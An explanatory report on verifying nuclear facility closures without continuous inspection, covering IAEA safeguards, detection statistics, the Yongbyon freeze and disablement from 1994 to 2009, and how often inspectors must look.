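# Verifying that closed weapons facilities and AI data centres stay idle without continuous inspection

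## What it takes to know that a closed facility stays closed

States sometimes agree to shut down a weapons-related facility, such as a reactor or a hall of centrifuges, without taking it apart. The owner keeps the building and most of the machines but promises not to run them. A verifier, usually a rival state or an international body, then has to judge whether the owner is keeping that promise. Its inspectors may visit four times a year, once a year or never, and the rest of the time it relies on whatever instruments, records and photographs it can get.

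How hard it is to verify that a facility stays closed depends partly on how thoroughly the owner has closed it. A facility is *idle* when nobody is using it for the activity that the agreement forbids, whether or not the equipment would still allow it. Three other terms describe what the owner has done to the plant. In a *freeze*, operations stop and the equipment stays in place, ready or nearly ready to run. In *disablement*, workers remove, cut or empty parts, so that restarting takes longer but remains possible. When diplomats were discussing this step for North Korea, *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* (Crail, 2007) gave drilling holes and pouring concrete in key areas as possible measures. In *dismantlement*, the facility is taken apart or destroyed, so that restarting means rebuilding.

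### The IAEA and its safeguards

Most experience with such judgements comes from nuclear facilities, and much of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna whose statute entered into force in 1957. The IAEA uses technical measures called *safeguards* to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare an operator's records with their own measurements, examine the layout of plants, swipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, and install seals and cameras. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

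In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) aims for "credible assurances" and deterrence through the risk of early detection, and it rules out absolute assurance.

Ordinary safeguards also allow a state to run an enrichment plant at full capacity, provided that it declares the plant and inspectors can account for the material. A closure agreement forbids running the plant at all. The IAEA can verify compliance with that kind of agreement too, because its statute lets it apply safeguards to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement when the parties ask.

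The IAEA classifies closed facilities by both their nuclear material and their equipment. A "shut-down" facility has stopped operating but still contains nuclear material and could restart quickly, which is close to a freeze. A "closed-down" facility has stopped permanently, and its owner has removed the material. It becomes "decommissioned for safeguards purposes" only when the IAEA has determined that the essential equipment is gone or inoperable. Until then, the agency keeps the right to return and check the plant's design, however long the plant has been idle.

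### Two routes to bomb material

The facilities in question matter because they make one of two materials.

The plutonium route needs three kinds of plant. A fuel fabrication plant turns uranium into fuel elements. A reactor irradiates them, and some of the uranium-238, the isotope that makes up about 99.3% of natural uranium, captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the radioactive waste in the spent fuel. Closing the reactor stops the creation of new plutonium, but spent fuel that has already left the reactor can still go to reprocessing. An agreement that covers only one kind of plant therefore leaves the verifier with substantial concerns about the other two.

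The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Centrifuges spin uranium in gas form to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238, raising the share of uranium-235 a little with each pass until it reaches the desired level. The IAEA classes uranium containing 20% or more uranium-235 as high enriched uranium.

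The IAEA judges how much material is dangerous by the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for high enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in processing, so neither is the physical minimum for a chain reaction. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

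### Levels of access

*Resident inspectors* live at or near the site and can enter it on any day. This arrangement provides the most information but is very expensive. In mid-2010 the IAEA had about 245 inspectors for more than 1,100 facilities, too few to post one at each.

Inspectors normally rely on *periodic visits*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019* counted almost 3,000 verifications that year and more than 13,000 days in the field, or a little over four days per verification. The amount of notice matters as much as the frequency of visits, because an owner who knows the date months ahead can hide evidence. The verifications included 149 "complementary accesses", which inspectors can demand with 24 hours' notice. In some cases the notice is only two hours, which is too short to hide much in a large plant.

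*Unattended instruments* stay in place after the inspectors leave. They include cameras, radiation detectors and seals, which show whether someone has opened or moved an item but don't prevent it. The IAEA had 23,300 seals and 1,416 surveillance cameras in use in 2015. Some instruments store their data until the next visit. Others transmit it to the agency, if the state consents, along with data on whether the instrument is working. Both kinds can produce the same record, but if the data is stored, the verifier may not learn of a restart until months later.

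*Observation from outside only* is the remaining option when the owner lets nobody in. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources. These are enough to follow construction. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told his board that North Korea had been extending an enrichment plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex since mid-September and that the extension was "externally complete" by late October, a claim limited to the outside of the building. He said only that a small reactor at the same complex was "probably" running, according to 24 Chasa's *МААЕ* (2026), which cites Reuters.

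A country can be at several of these levels at once. Iran let inspectors visit its Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has kept them out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

### Four claims that people run together

When an official announces that a plant "remains closed", the sentence can carry at least four meanings:

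- this facility is idle now;
- it was idle throughout the time since the last visit;
- it cannot restart quickly;
- no other facility does the same work.

Corrin is a hypothetical enrichment plant with 3,000 centrifuges in a single hall. Its owner has agreed to stop them and leave them in place. Inspectors visit on 1 March and 1 September, and the hall has no instruments between visits. The inspectors could therefore find the centrifuges stopped on both dates even if the owner had run them in between.

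On 1 September the inspectors find every centrifuge at rest, so Corrin is idle now. But the owner may have run the hall from April to July, moved the product elsewhere and switched off in August. Alternatively, the owner may have left the machines off all summer, only to start them on the morning of 2 September. It would then always be true that Corrin was idle over the summer, but no longer true that it is idle now.

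Suppose instead that Corrin was idle all summer and still is. If the power supply works and cylinders of uranium gas are stored next door, a crew might have it enriching again within days, so the verifier would have very little time to react even though the owner has complied so far. An owner could also cheat from April to July and then cut out the pipework in August. Inspectors in September would find a plant that could not restart for a year but had already been used to break the agreement.

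Finally, all three claims about Corrin can be true while an unreported second hall eighty kilometres away enriches uranium. Corrin could also be the only such plant in the country and be running at full speed.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. A competent visit is usually enough to show that a facility is "idle now". For example, when an IAEA team reached Yongbyon on 14 July 2007, North Korea said it had shut down five facilities that day, and the team confirmed it (IAEA, 2007). "Shut down" covered more than one condition, though. Two of the five were reactors that North Korea had never finished, and Crail's account shows that the relevant finding for those was that nobody had resumed building them.

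Showing that a plant has been idle since the last visit is harder than showing that it is idle now, because evidence of any activity has to last until the next inspection. A stopped centrifuge doesn't show when it last ran. In the IAEA's statistical terms, the chance of detecting an event depends on how often inspectors look, how long the traces last, and how reliably the method recognises traces that are present. Seals and cameras help because they create a lasting record of brief events.

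How quickly a plant can restart is an engineering question that depends on which parts are missing, how long replacements would take, and whether the owner has spares. For each facility, the IAEA draws up an "essential equipment list" of items that affect whether the plant can run, which inspectors can compare with what they find. The agency's general objectives for states under comprehensive safeguards are to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. These objectives do not cover restart speed, so an agreement that depends on slow restart has to include its own requirement for it.

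Work at Corrin, however thorough, cannot show that the country has no second facility like it. That would take a search of the whole country, which could at best find no signs of one. The IAEA learned this when it discovered undeclared material and activities in states whose declared sites it was already inspecting. It responded in the 1990s with a programme that led to the additional protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and access. Only for states with such a protocol will it draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. Even that conclusion rests on finding "no indications" of anything else.

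This gap mattered in North Korea in 2007. While inspectors were confirming the shutdown, US officials were still pressing the country to declare a suspected uranium-enrichment programme. North Korea had not acknowledged having one, and Crail adds that US intelligence officials were less sure of its extent than they had been in 2002.

Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan is an odder case because Iran has declared it. It did so on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, when the attacks began. According to Libnanews, the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) confirms that the agency has never inspected it. The verifier knows that another facility exists but can make none of the other three claims about it.

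### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can miss a restart or wrongly accuse the owner of an idle facility. If it misses a restart, others lose time in which they could have responded. A false accusation may wreck a working agreement, and the owner learns from it that complying brings no benefit.

Statisticians call a false accusation a type I error and a missed restart a type II error. For a given quality of evidence, making one less likely makes the other more likely. A verifier that raises the alarm at every warm roof will catch more restarts but also accuse more idle plants. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm low, such as 1%, when it tests accounts of nuclear material. In sampling, it aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the level of effort.

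Let *p* be the verifier's estimate, before the check, of the probability that the owner has restarted the facility. Let *d* be the chance that the check detects a real restart, and *a* the chance that it raises an alarm at an idle facility. After an alarm, the probability of a restart is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*). If there is no alarm, it is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). The table uses an invented value of 5% for *p*.

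| Check | Catches a restart (*d*) | False alarm (*a*) | Restart probability after a quiet result | Restart probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough visit | 90% | 1% | 0.5% | 83% |
| Cursory visit | 20% | 1% | 4.1% | 51% |
| Ambiguous distant sensor | 50% | 10% | 2.8% | 21% |

A cursory visit that finds nothing provides almost no reassurance, because it lowers the estimate only from 5% to about 4%. Roughly four in five of the distant sensor's alarms would be false. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. A government that began at 30% would put the probability of a restart at 68% after the same ambiguous alarm. Governments with different starting estimates can therefore disagree about what a satellite image means without either of them misreading it.

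A verifier may also be unable to reach a verdict. Arab News reports that in November 2026 the IAEA was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. That statement neither establishes nor rules out diversion, though in a crisis people can easily mistake it for a finding that Iran did divert material.

A verifier usually resolves a doubtful alarm by taking a second, closer look. When a seal is broken or a recording has a gap, the IAEA checks the material itself rather than treating the fault as proof that material is missing. This requires access to the facility. A verifier limited to satellite images can only seek more images and wait, and an owner with nothing to hide may have no way to clear itself without letting inspectors in.

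## Freezing, disabling and dismantling at Yongbyon, 1994 to 2009

The *reversibility* of a closure covers the *restart time*, which is the time from the decision to resume until the facility operates again, and the production rate that the owner can regain. If a plant restarts after *T* years and then makes *r* kilograms a year, the owner has *r* × (*t* − *T*) kilograms of new material *t* years after the decision.

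Ranking two closures by restart time alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that one plant can be running in two months but makes only 6 kg a year, while another needs two years but makes 60 kg a year. The quick plant is the greater worry at first, but the slow plant's total output overtakes it less than three months after the slow plant starts up. Three years after the decision to restart, the slow plant has made 60 kg and the quick one 17 kg.

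Yongbyon is a good test of this definition because North Korea closed the same three plants there in 1994 and again in 2007, on different terms, and later reversed both closures. The plants were a fuel fabrication plant, a small reactor rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, and a reprocessing plant that North Korea calls the Radiochemical Laboratory. *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin 2012) puts the reactor's output at about 6 kg of plutonium a year. At that rate, it would take about sixteen months to make one significant quantity (8 kg). In 1994 North Korea was also building two much larger reactors, rated at 50 and 200 megawatts.

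### The freeze

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms control NGO, North Korea promised to freeze its reactors, seal its reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle both. It also promised to store its spent fuel and not reprocess it in North Korea. In return it would receive fuel oil, economic cooperation and two modern power reactors. Alvarez (2020), who went to North Korea as a US official that autumn, recalls that the first task was to secure about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The rods contained plutonium. Technicians packed them into cans, which the IAEA sealed.

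The freeze covered the three plants and the two construction sites. The IAEA kept resident inspectors at Yongbyon throughout. By the IAEA's account, they worked in pairs, usually for two weeks at a time, while 15 cameras recorded around the clock. They normally told their hosts the evening before which facilities they would visit, but could also carry out a surprise inspection within an hour.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found the IAEA confident that operations and construction had stopped at all five frozen facilities. But North Korea would not let the agency monitor the tanks of liquid waste at the reprocessing plant. The waste held evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1994, and moving or altering it could destroy that evidence. Inspectors could therefore confirm that the plants were idle, but they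 were becoming less able to verify what had happened there before the freeze. The IAEA also complained in 1998 about limits on its visits to support buildings at the frozen sites.

The freeze ended in a dispute over uranium enrichment, a different route to the bomb. In October 2002 American negotiators accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the United States and its partners then stopped the next shipment of fuel oil. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that the agency then proposed moving to ordinary safeguards, which would have let the reactor run. North Korea replied that the freeze rested on its agreement with Washington and was not a matter for discussion with the IAEA.

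On 21 December North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. They cut those at the spent fuel pond the next day, and those at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant by 24 December. They also covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. Inspectors were there watching, so the IAEA knew about each step almost at once. North Korea told them to expect the reactor to run again within one to two months. The last two inspectors, who were due to leave on 31 December, took the broken seals home with them.

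That forecast was accurate. On 6 February 2003, eight weeks after the letter that ended the freeze, North Korea announced that the reactor was operating, and commercial satellite photographs confirmed activity there in March. North Korean officials later claimed to have reprocessed all 8,000 stored rods between January and June. Nikitin gives a likely yield of 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, more than three significant quantities. Nobody outside the country could confirm the amount, but American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004.

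None of that plutonium came from the restarted reactor, which at 6 kg a year could have made only about 2 or 3 kg by June. At Yongbyon, the formula for new production therefore needs an extra term for the plutonium already in spent fuel, which a reprocessing plant can extract within months.

### What eight years of neglect did

The reactor and the reprocessing plant restarted quickly because the freeze had not disabled them and North Korea (the DPRK) had maintained them. Albright and Brannan (2007) explain in *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* that IAEA inspectors watched maintenance at both plants between 1994 and 2003.

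North Korea did not maintain the fuel fabrication plant, apparently because it already had a large stock of fresh fuel. The parts of the plant that handled very corrosive chemicals fell into disrepair after about a year. The worst damage was in the fluorination building, where workers treated uranium oxide with fluorine compounds as a step in making uranium metal. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, learned on a visit in August 2007 that the North Koreans had abandoned the building. They had assembled replacement equipment in a side building, but he judged it makeshift and able to handle only small amounts.

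The two unfinished reactors were in even worse condition. By 2008 Hecker considered both beyond saving and thought North Korea "would have to start over". Albright and Brannan agreed about the 200-megawatt reactor, which the weather had reportedly ruined. They were less sure about the 50-megawatt reactor, and suggested that North Korea formally abandon it and perhaps damage its vessel.

Nikitin cites a CIA estimate that the two large reactors could have made about 275 kg of plutonium a year, against 6 kg from the small one. The freeze did very little to delay a restart, because North Korea needed only eight weeks to resume operation after eight years of closure. But it removed more than nine-tenths of the production capacity North Korea could have had, assuming, as the CIA's figure does, that it would have finished reactors that were still years from completion in 1994. This loss of capacity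 was the freeze's most durable result, and it was caused by rust and weather rather than by anything the agreement required.

### From freezing to disabling

American officials concluded from the 2003 restart that they should not accept another freeze. By 2004 the State Department was using "disablement" to mean something stronger than a freeze. The idea entered the Six-Party Talks, in which the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas negotiated over the North's nuclear programme. North Korea shut the plants down in July 2007 and agreed in October to disable them.

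How much delay disablement should cause was a matter of dispute. The United States first suggested destructive measures, some of them effectively permanent. Albright and Brannan describe several that negotiators could have chosen:

- spreading gadolinium oxide, a powder that absorbs neutrons, among the reactor's graphite blocks, which would probably have forced North Korea to replace the graphite;
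- pumping hydrochloric acid through the pipes of the reprocessing plant;
- filling that plant's *hot cells*, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control, with concrete.

North Korea objected that destroying equipment amounted to dismantlement, which belonged in a later agreement. The verifiers might need to examine the graphite and certain filters to work out how much plutonium North Korea had already made, and a measure that made restarting nearly impossible could also prevent that check. By September 2007 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, was asking only for steps that would delay a restart by about a year.

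Albright and Brannan also wanted North Korea to stop maintaining the plants except where safety required it. Letting the fuel plant decay would lengthen the restart time with every idle month, without further effort. Inspectors would still have to check that safety work didn't include forbidden repairs. When Hecker visited in February 2008, Yongbyon officials told him that they could do no maintenance at all and would lose the ability to restart if this lasted long enough, but they didn't say how long.

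### The twelve actions

According to Crail's *Disablement Begins But Process Unclear*, the work began on 5 November 2007 and was due to finish on 31 December. It soon fell behind schedule because the pond meant for the reactor's fuel was full of radioactive debris, its water level was too low, and the water treatment plant did not work.

*Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008) gives the fullest account of what the teams did. Hecker inspected the plants on 14 February 2008 and photographed the disabled equipment. Yongbyon officials gave him a list of twelve actions.

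| Facility | Action | State on 14 February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication plant | 1. Remove and store three tanks for dissolving uranium ore concentrate | Done |
| Fuel fabrication plant | 2. Remove and store seven conversion furnaces, with their bricks and sand | Done |
| Fuel fabrication plant | 3. Remove and store both casting furnaces, their vacuum system and eight lathes | Done |
| Fuel fabrication plant | 4. Bag and store nearly five tons of uranium oxide powder under IAEA monitoring | Done |
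| Reactor | 5. Cut out sections of the secondary cooling pipes | Done |
| Reactor | 6. Remove the wooden interior of the cooling tower | Done |
| Reactor | 7. Discharge all 8,000 fuel rods | 1,440 discharged |
| Reactor | 8. Remove and store the drives that move the control rods | Waiting for action 7 |
| Reprocessing plant | 9. Cut the cable and remove the drive of the trolley that brings in spent fuel | Done |
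| Reprocessing plant | 10. Cut two of the four steam lines | Done |
| Reprocessing plant | 11. Remove the crane and door actuators that let spent fuel in | Done |
| Reprocessing plant | 12. Remove the drives of the machines that cut open the fuel rods | Done |

The United States counted eleven actions. It left out the bagging of the oxide powder (4), treated the cooling pipes and the tower interior (5 and 6) as one action, and added making the stored fresh fuel unusable, which North Korea had not listed. North Korea could therefore say it had completed ten of twelve actions, while the United States credited it with eight of eleven.

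Hecker thought that removing the tanks and furnaces from the fuel plant was a serious step. Without them, North Korea could not dissolve ore concentrate or turn it into uranium metal, and without the casting furnaces and lathes it could not shape the metal into rods. The middle of the plant was already in ruins.

Cutting the pipes and stripping the tower left the reactor without its normal way to shed heat. Removing the fuel mattered more, because used rods are very difficult to put back once they are in the pond's water, so a restart needs a new core. Unloading began in mid-December at 80 rods a day, a pace that would have emptied the reactor in 100 days. North Korea then slowed to 30 a day, complaining that the other countries were late with the fuel oil and political concessions they had promised. At that pace, the remaining 6,560 rods would have taken another 219 days, until late September.

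The Americans cared about the fresh fuel because North Korea would need a new core to restart the reactor. It had less than a quarter of a core ready to load. It also had about 12,000 bare rods made for the unfinished 50-megawatt reactor, which Hecker thought workers could adapt by machining them and adding a magnesium-alloy casing. Bending the rods would have added several months to a restart, because North Korea would have had to recast them. If it had sold them abroad, it would have had to rebuild the whole fuel plant and make new metal, which would have added about a year. North Korea did neither, and Nikitin could not establish whether it had ever agreed to do either.

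All four actions at the reprocessing plant affected the entrance, where spent fuel arrives and machines cut it open. The hot cells and plutonium laboratories stayed intact because treating the building's roughly 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid waste would require some of the equipment. The North Koreans argued that the whole plant was disabled because fuel could not enter it. Hecker accepted that the actions were substantial but thought North Korea could reverse them within months.

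### How long a restart would take

When about a quarter of the fuel had been removed from the reactor, Hecker estimated that North Korea would need 6 to 12 months to restart all three plants. Removing the rest and disabling or selling the fresh fuel would raise this to 12 to 18 months. After restarting, North Korea could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, and could continue for four to six years even without a working fuel plant. It could not expand production for five to ten years because the larger reactors were beyond repair. Dismantling the plants would probably have prevented it from making any plutonium over the same period.

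These figures concern plutonium that North Korea had not yet produced. A restarted reactor would need sixteen months to make 8 kg. Nikitin mentions an estimate of five months for the spent fuel to cool, and reprocessing would take another three or four months. Including Hecker's 6 to 12 months, North Korea would need between two and a half and three years from the decision to restart to obtain a new significant quantity of separated plutonium.

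The 8,000 rods from the reactor offered a much shorter route because they already contained plutonium, 10 to 12 kg by Hecker's estimate and 7 to 8 kg by Nikitin's later one. The reactor had stopped in July 2007, so by the middle of 2008 the rods had cooled for long enough to be reprocessed. North Korea needed only to finish unloading them and repair the entrance to the reprocessing plant. Discharging the fuel made the reactor harder to restart but also brought the rods a stage closer to reprocessing, so it was acceptable only while inspectors could keep the spent fuel pond under seal.

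Hecker saw a problem with leaving the rods there and urged the six governments to let North Korea reprocess them once more under IAEA supervision, and then to ship out about 12 kg of plutonium rather than 50,000 kg of dangerous and unstable spent fuel. The United States had already rejected a similar plan because, according to Albright and Brannan, North Korea would have held more weapons-usable plutonium in the meantime and the reprocessing plant would have had to keep working. Neither plan went ahead, so the fuel stayed in the pond.

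### Why the parts stayed at Yongbyon

Most of the disablement consisted of removing machines and storing them. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2008* show lathes and motors wrapped in clear plastic, and furnace bricks stacked beside bags of sand. The machines were intact, and whoever held them could reinstall them.

The United States had wanted to ship the parts out of the country. *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, reports that North Korea refused because it regarded that as dismantlement, but apparently offered to store them anywhere on its own territory. The Americans chose Yongbyon because the parts were too contaminated to take to a clean site. They went into sealed, monitored storage there, still within easy reach of the plants.

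### The reversal

On 26 June 2008 North Korea handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities, and the next day it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The demolition added little to the time needed for a restart, since workers had already stripped the tower's interior. Hecker later said, in the Arms Control Association's *Work at North Korea Reactor Site Unclear*, that North Korea could reconnect the cooling pipes in "days to a week" and rebuild the tower during the six months or so it would need to prepare fuel. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, told VOA that North Korea might not need a tower, because it could cool the reactor with river water. Outsiders had recognised the 2003 restart partly by the tower's steam plume, so the demolition may also have left verifiers with less information.

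North Korea expected to be taken off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism in exchange for the declaration. The United States held back because the two sides had not agreed how to verify the declaration. North Korea stopped the disablement work on 14 August and announced this on 26 August, adding that it would soon consider restoring the plants.

In September North Korea moved some equipment out of storage. On 22 September it asked the IAEA to take its seals and cameras off the reprocessing plant, and it then barred inspectors from the building. It said it would bring nuclear material into the plant within a week. PBS News Hour's *N. Korea Bars U.N. Inspectors From Nuclear Plant* (2008) reports that the seals on the discharged fuel rods stayed in place and that the IAEA kept watching the other sites. Lewis thought the reversal was modest because North Korea could undo it just by returning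 the equipment and letting the monitors seal it again. American and IAEA staff were also still on site, so Washington could follow events as they happened.

The two governments reached an understanding on verification in early October 2008, the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 11 October, and the equipment was back in storage by November. Disablement resumed at 15 rods a day, less than a fifth of the original pace, according to slides by Hecker published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022). By early April 2009, North Korea had moved about 6,400 of the 8,000 rods to the cooling pond. The control rod drives were still in the reactor and the fresh fuel was still usable.

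The understanding on verification had meanwhile collapsed because North Korea denied agreeing to let inspectors take samples. On 5 April 2009 it launched a long-range rocket, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch. On 14 April North Korea told the inspectors to leave. A three-person IAEA team and four American experts had been living at the site, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), and all of them left within days.

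### The estimates and the dates

On 25 April, eleven days after expelling the inspectors, North Korea said it was reprocessing again. Experts cited by Nikitin had estimated that a restart would take six to eight weeks, including time to test the pipes for leaks and bring in chemicals. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center gave two to four months as the usual assumption and raised the question of whether a restart within ten days was even possible. North Korea may have saved some time by doing part of the work during its brief reversal in September.

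On 13 June North Korea claimed to have reprocessed more than a third of the fuel, and in November it said it had finished all 8,000 rods by the end of August. Capacity figures in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggest that the June claim was possible if the plant started in late April. One process line can handle about 110 tonnes a year, so in the seven weeks to 13 June it could have treated about 15 of the 50 tonnes, or 30%. Recent improvements had raised the plant's capacity by 30%, which would bring the share to about 38%.

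The end date is less informative. If the restart had taken the expected six to eight weeks and the reprocessing another three to four months, North Korea would have finished between late August and early October. So even if the claim of completion by the end of August was true, the restart could have been either very fast or at the quick end of the experts' range. With no inspectors present, nobody could determine which. In any of these cases, the reprocessing plant was running again in well under the year that American negotiators had aimed for.

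In April 2009 Russian experts quoted in RIA Novosti's *Experts say N. Korea needs 1 year to restart nuclear program* (2009) expected the reactor to restart in about three months, but North Korea did not announce a restart until 2 April 2013. The Daily Maverick reported that Hecker then told an interviewer the work would take at least six months. CBS News' *U.S. institute* carried a shorter forecast by analysts at Johns Hopkins University, who judged from satellite images taken up to 22 May that the reactor might be one or two months from running, if it had fuel. The reactor restarted that year, less than nine months after the announcement.

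| Plant and condition | Who estimated, and when | Expected restart time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor after the freeze | North Korea, December 2002 | 1 to 2 months | Announced as running about six weeks later |
| All three plants, partly disabled | Hecker, March 2008 | 6 to 12 months | Reprocessing resumed in 2009, the reactor in 2013 |
| Reprocessing plant, disabled | Experts cited by Nikitin, 2008 | 6 to 8 weeks | North Korea claimed a restart after 11 days |
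| Reactor, disabled | Russian experts in RIA Novosti, April 2009 | About 3 months | No restart for four years |
| Reactor, disabled | Hecker in the Daily Maverick, April 2013 | At least 6 months | Restarted in under nine months |

The four-year gap is consistent with Hecker's 2008 estimate of how fast North Korea could restart if it tried, because it seems not to have tried in earnest until 2013. During those years it could also pursue uranium enrichment. In 2010, the building where Hecker had photographed the stored lathes turned out to house a hall of centrifuges.

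### Time bought cheaply, or paid for twice

Partial disablement added an estimated 4 to 11 months to the time needed to restart the reactor. The freeze had left it one to two months from running, and Hecker estimated 6 to 12 months after partial disablement. In the added time, the reactor could have made roughly 2 to 5.5 kg of plutonium. The State Department approved about $20 million for the work, including the wages of North Korean labourers, and the US agency that supplied the technical teams put its own costs at about $15 million. The money also paid for American experts to work inside the plants for well over a year, and North Korea handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records.

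Disablement accounts for only part of a larger figure that supporters can also cite. The reactor made no plutonium between July 2007 and 2013, and six years at 6 kg a year comes to about 36 kg. Disablement can explain at most the first year or so of the delay after the inspectors left. The rest came from North Korea's own choices, or from shortages that nobody outside the country has documented.

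The opposing argument is that the United States paid twice for the same closure. It had supplied fuel oil from 1994 in return for shutting these three plants. In 2007 it and its partners promised a further million tons of oil or its equivalent, along with relief from sanctions, for shutting them again. The $35 million for technical work was small by comparison. North Korea also kept every removed part within reach, so it could halt or reverse the work whenever it was unhappy with the talks. In September 2008 Lewis made the reverse complaint, arguing that Washington wanted North Korea to "pay twice" for coming off the terrorism list, first by disabling the plants and then by accepting intrusive verification.

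The evidence that inexpensive disabling measures can delay a restart is much stronger for the reactor than for the reprocessing plant. Restarting the reactor required fuel, cooling and months of work, and the reactor would then have taken years to produce enough new plutonium for a bomb. The reprocessing plant had lost only the machinery at its entrance, and a full load of irradiated fuel was stored nearby. In 2009, as in 2003, North Korea's first additional plutonium came from fuel that had been under IAEA seal. Shipping that fuel abroad would have removed this quick source of plutonium whatever the plant's condition, but Albright and Brannan expected shipment to take at least a few years, and the agreement lasted eighteen months.

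## How often inspectors must look

*Timely detection* means discovering a restart early enough for other governments to respond before the owner has a dangerous amount of the forbidden material. Besides the restart time *R*, four lengths of time decide whether a schedule of visits can achieve it:

- *P*, the production time, is how long the restarted plant needs to make a dangerous amount, taken here as one significant quantity.
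- *I* is the longest interval between visits.
- *A* is the time inspectors need to turn what they saw into a finding, including laboratory work and any return visit.
- *D* is the time governments need to agree on a response and carry it out.

In the worst case, the owner begins work the day after the inspectors leave. If the repairs are visible, the next team will notice them up to *I* months later, and the response will be complete after a further *A* + *D*. The verifier therefore needs

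*I* + *A* + *D* < *R* + *P*.

If inspectors would notice nothing until the plant was running, the worst case is a start-up on the day after a visit. The restart time then gives no warning, and the condition becomes

*I* + *A* + *D* < *P*.

Many real closures fall between these two conditions, because the time in *R* counts only when the work leaves traces where inspectors go. If a restart takes nine months but the owner spends the first six making fuel in an uninspected building, only the last three months count.

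A reactor that makes 6 kg of plutonium a year needs 16 months of operation to make 8 kg. This example assumes that it could restart in nine months, the middle of Hecker's range for partly disabled Yongbyon, and that analysis takes one month and the response six. If the repairs are visible, the interval between visits must be shorter than 9 + 16 − 1 − 6 = 18 months. If the reactor could restart in one month, the limit would fall to 10 months. Each extra month of restart time therefore lets the verifier wait a month longer between visits. If the repairs are not visible, restart time doesn't extend the interval, and the limit is 16 − 1 − 6 = 9 months for both reactors.

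The third row of the table uses the estimates for Yongbyon's reprocessing plant in 2008.

| Facility | *R* (months) | *P* (months) | Longest interval if repairs are visible | Longest interval if only operation is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, partly disabled | 9 | 16 | 18 months | 9 months |
| Reactor, ready to run | 1 | 16 | 10 months | 9 months |
| Reprocessing plant with spent fuel nearby | 1.5 | 3.5 | None | None |

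No schedule of visits works for the reprocessing plant, because analysis and response take seven months and the owner needs only five. Posting inspectors there permanently would bring *I* and *A* close to zero, but a six-month response would still come too late. The verifier would have to get the spent fuel moved away or persuade governments to respond faster.

The figures for the two reactors leave out the eight or nine months needed for cooling and reprocessing after the plutonium forms in the fuel, which makes them cautious. However, they also assume that the owner starts with no plutonium, which is optimistic. An owner with 5 kg of separated plutonium hidden away would need only 3 kg more, which the reactor could make in six months. The longest interval would then fall from 18 months to 8 for the partly disabled reactor, and from 10 months to zero for the one that is ready to run. North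 Korea's refusal in the 1990s to let the IAEA monitor its waste tanks, which held evidence of past production, therefore also affected how often inspectors needed to visit the reactor.

### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA set its own deadlines for detecting a related problem, the removal of existing nuclear material. It based them on the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its 2001 safeguards glossary lists a target detection time for each broad category of material.

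| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, or unirradiated mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

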